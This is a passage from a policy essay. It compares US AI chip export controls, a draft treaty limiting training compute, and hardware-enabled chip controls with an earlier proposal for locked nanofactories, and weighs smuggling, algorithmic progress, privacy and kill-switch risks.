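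In November, Congress was considering adding three export-control bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). His support for stronger chip restrictions was new and significant, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main bill would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by 5 December.

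### Treaties that count chips

Unlike export controls, which one country can impose on others, a treaty would also have to restrict the countries that wrote it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries that joined would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities and ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations.

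An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a good training run might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years,

to reach the banned amount. A hidden cluster of 760 would need 38 days. The small threshold therefore gives inspectors a wide margin of safety, but it also brings many universities and small companies under the treaty, since 16 H100s fill only two standard servers.

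The hardest part would be the first count of chips, because inspectors could watch the few plants that make new ones but would also have to find those already sold. Suppose ten million exist and inspectors account for 98%. The other 200,000 could reach the banned amount of computation in about three and a half hours if one country had them all in one place. Companies also lose records and throw away broken equipment, so anyone hiding chips would have an excuse for the missing ones. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with small amounts of material that go missing inside large plants.

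### The two schemes side by side

The table compares CRN's scheme with American chip rules, including the pending ones, and with proposals for chips that enforce rules themselves.

| Feature | Restricted nanofactory | American chip rules | Hardware-enabled proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority controls | Every design the machine builds | Who may buy or rent chips, and how many | How owners use the chips |
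| Who gives permission | A central library signs each approved design | The Commerce Department licenses certain sales | Whoever holds the signing keys, perhaps several governments |
| How the authority learns the location | A physical network connection | Inspections, company statements or timed signals, if the bill passes | Timed signals |
| What happens on disconnection | In the strictest version, the machine permanently disables itself | The chip keeps working | The chip might work until its licence expires |
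| Who can switch a machine off | The central controller | Nobody, under the present rules | The licence issuer, by refusing to renew |
| What happens if someone opens it | It alerts the controller, and police arrest the culprit | Nothing automatic | An enclosure resists or records the attempt |

Of the proposed controls on AI chips, hardware-enabled ones come closest to CRN's plan. They also cope better with lost connections, because a chip with a thirty-day licence would keep working through most storms and cable faults. A thief could use a stolen chip for up to thirty days, but that would matter less than thirty days with a stolen nanofactory.

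Current law has much less in common with CRN's plan, mainly because the law depends on knowing who the user is. Phoenix and Treder wanted a machine that would be safe in anybody's home, so it would hardly matter if a shell company bought one. An H200 chip does the same work for an army as for a hospital, so the control has failed once the chip is sold to the wrong customer.

CRN wanted to stop any country or bloc from monopolising nanofactories, whereas American chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. Even Huang, who opposes many of the controls, told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

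### Chips cannot copy themselves

A smuggled chip cannot make more chips. If smugglers divert 100,000 a year and each lasts five years, the illicit stock levels off at 500,000. That would be enough to train a very powerful model, but stopping half of the smuggling would halve the stock. With nanofactories, stopping half of the smugglers would be almost useless, because a single unrestricted machine could build replacements for all the ones they lost. Unlike CRN's locks, chip controls can therefore do some good even if they often fail.

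Stealing a chip to study it is also less useful, because a rival may learn something about the design but still needs a plant that can manufacture it. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. According to McGuire, another bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of an older type of machine that China can still buy. The AI industry already has the arrangement that a Foresight Institute essay predicted for nanofactories, in which very expensive plants make machines that cannot make more machines.

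Concentration may not last, however. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and China is spending heavily on doing so. CRN hoped to remove that motive by giving everyone access to the first nanofactory. Huang argues similarly for exports, saying the United States is best served if the world builds its AI on American technology. Cheap foreign chips can discourage a company from developing its own. They are less likely to discourage a government that expects the supply to be cut off, and in the meantime they help its AI developers. The January rule's cap of 50% is meant to get some of the benefits of both selling chips and restricting them, but it leaves China with a reason to build its own industry and with a large number of American chips.

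### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A limit on chips also weakens as software improves. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After five years, 760 chips could do what would take about 24,000 today, and sixteen chips could match a banned training run in two months instead of five years. The authorities would have to keep lowering their thresholds and monitoring people who own fewer and fewer chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft tries to avoid this by restricting some AI research as well, but a government can't keep track of ideas by counting them, as it can with chips.

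CRN's scheme would have been less vulnerable to this problem, since a cleverer design would still need a signature. But progress could still have undermined it. Phoenix expected better tools to make it cheaper every year to build a nanofactory from scratch, and a nanofactory built that way would have no locks.

### Approving products or limiting an input

Most compute rules don't regulate what a chip produces, so 12 million TPP counts the same whether the customer is designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. The nearest equivalent for nanofactories would be a cap on their electricity, which would help slow an arms race but would not stop an owner from making a single very dangerous product. CRN wanted to approve each product because it was worried about individual products as well as quantities.

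The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, included controls on a product of AI chips, the weights of certain models. The government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights. One reason to control chips rather than weights is that weights can't be recalled once somebody has published them.

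Hardware such as Petrie and Aarne's could bring compute controls closer to CRN's design. A chip might run a large model only if an approved body had tested and signed it. But that approval would be much harder to get right than approval of a hearing aid, which a reviewer can test because it does the same few things for every owner. Approving a general-purpose AI model is more like approving another nanofactory, because the model can write a school essay or help to find a flaw in a bank's software, depending on what its user asks.

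### Privacy, back doors and the off switch

Detailed usage reports could reveal a company's research plans to a regulator, and to anyone who hacked the regulator. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors propose a good solution to part of this problem. The guarantee processor could check compliance inside the data centre and send out only a signed statement that the owner had followed the rules, so the regulator would not need to see the model or the data. AI chips are also mostly in data centres, so controlling them threatens privacy less than CRN's scheme, in which the controller would know what every household made. The threat would grow if better algorithms meant regulators had to include ordinary computers.

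Security is a harder problem, because a feature that lets a government stop a chip might let a hacker stop it too, and a single mistake could affect millions of chips. Nvidia has argued publicly against building kill switches into its products for this reason. In the 1990s the American government promoted a similar idea, the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the officials' access.

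Supporters can reply that a location check does not need an off switch, and that outsiders could inspect an open design for mistakes. Both replies reduce the danger to honest owners, but they don't guarantee that the mechanism will resist a dishonest owner, who has the chip in a private building and plenty of time. In October 2025, university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. Phoenix and Treder's phrase "virtually unbreakable" would be as unwise for chips as it was for nanofactories. Surprise inspections could catch some of the tampering that the hardware did not detect, but only where governments let inspectors in.

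The most serious objection is that if Washington could shut down data centres abroad, every foreign hospital and bank that relied on them would depend on its goodwill. Even the suspicion of such control can do damage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Countries that fear an American shutdown will pay more for chips that cannot be switched off remotely, much as they paid for their own satellite navigation.

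Several governments could share the keys, so that no single one could change the rules or refuse a licence. Petrie and Aarne intended their hardware partly for international treaties, where shared keys would make sense. But this arrangement would be slow in an emergency, and a country with its own chip plants could leave whenever it liked. CRN never solved this problem for nanofactories either. With compute controls, however, the rest of the world would probably have months or years to respond while the country that left built more chips.

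### Did the compute proposals borrow from CRN?

None of the compute proposals discussed here is known to cite CRN. They resemble CRN's proposal because both drew on ideas from computer security. Phoenix and Treder borrowed their locks from smart cards and digital rights management. In the same years, Intel, Microsoft and other companies were developing "trusted computing", in which a chip proves to an outsider what software a machine is running. Hardware-enabled mechanisms rely on a later version of that idea.

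Both also drew on arms control. Phoenix and Treder's paper cites Gubrud's analysis as the best on a nanotechnology arms race, and Gubrud had proposed monitoring at agreed sites. Writers on compute often compare chips with enriched uranium, and Rehman cites the practice of nuclear inspectors when criticizing scheduled visits. Both groups were dealing with a dangerous general-purpose machine and could draw on earlier practices of locking machines to protect films and counting materials to prevent war, so they could easily have arrived at similar plans without reading each other.
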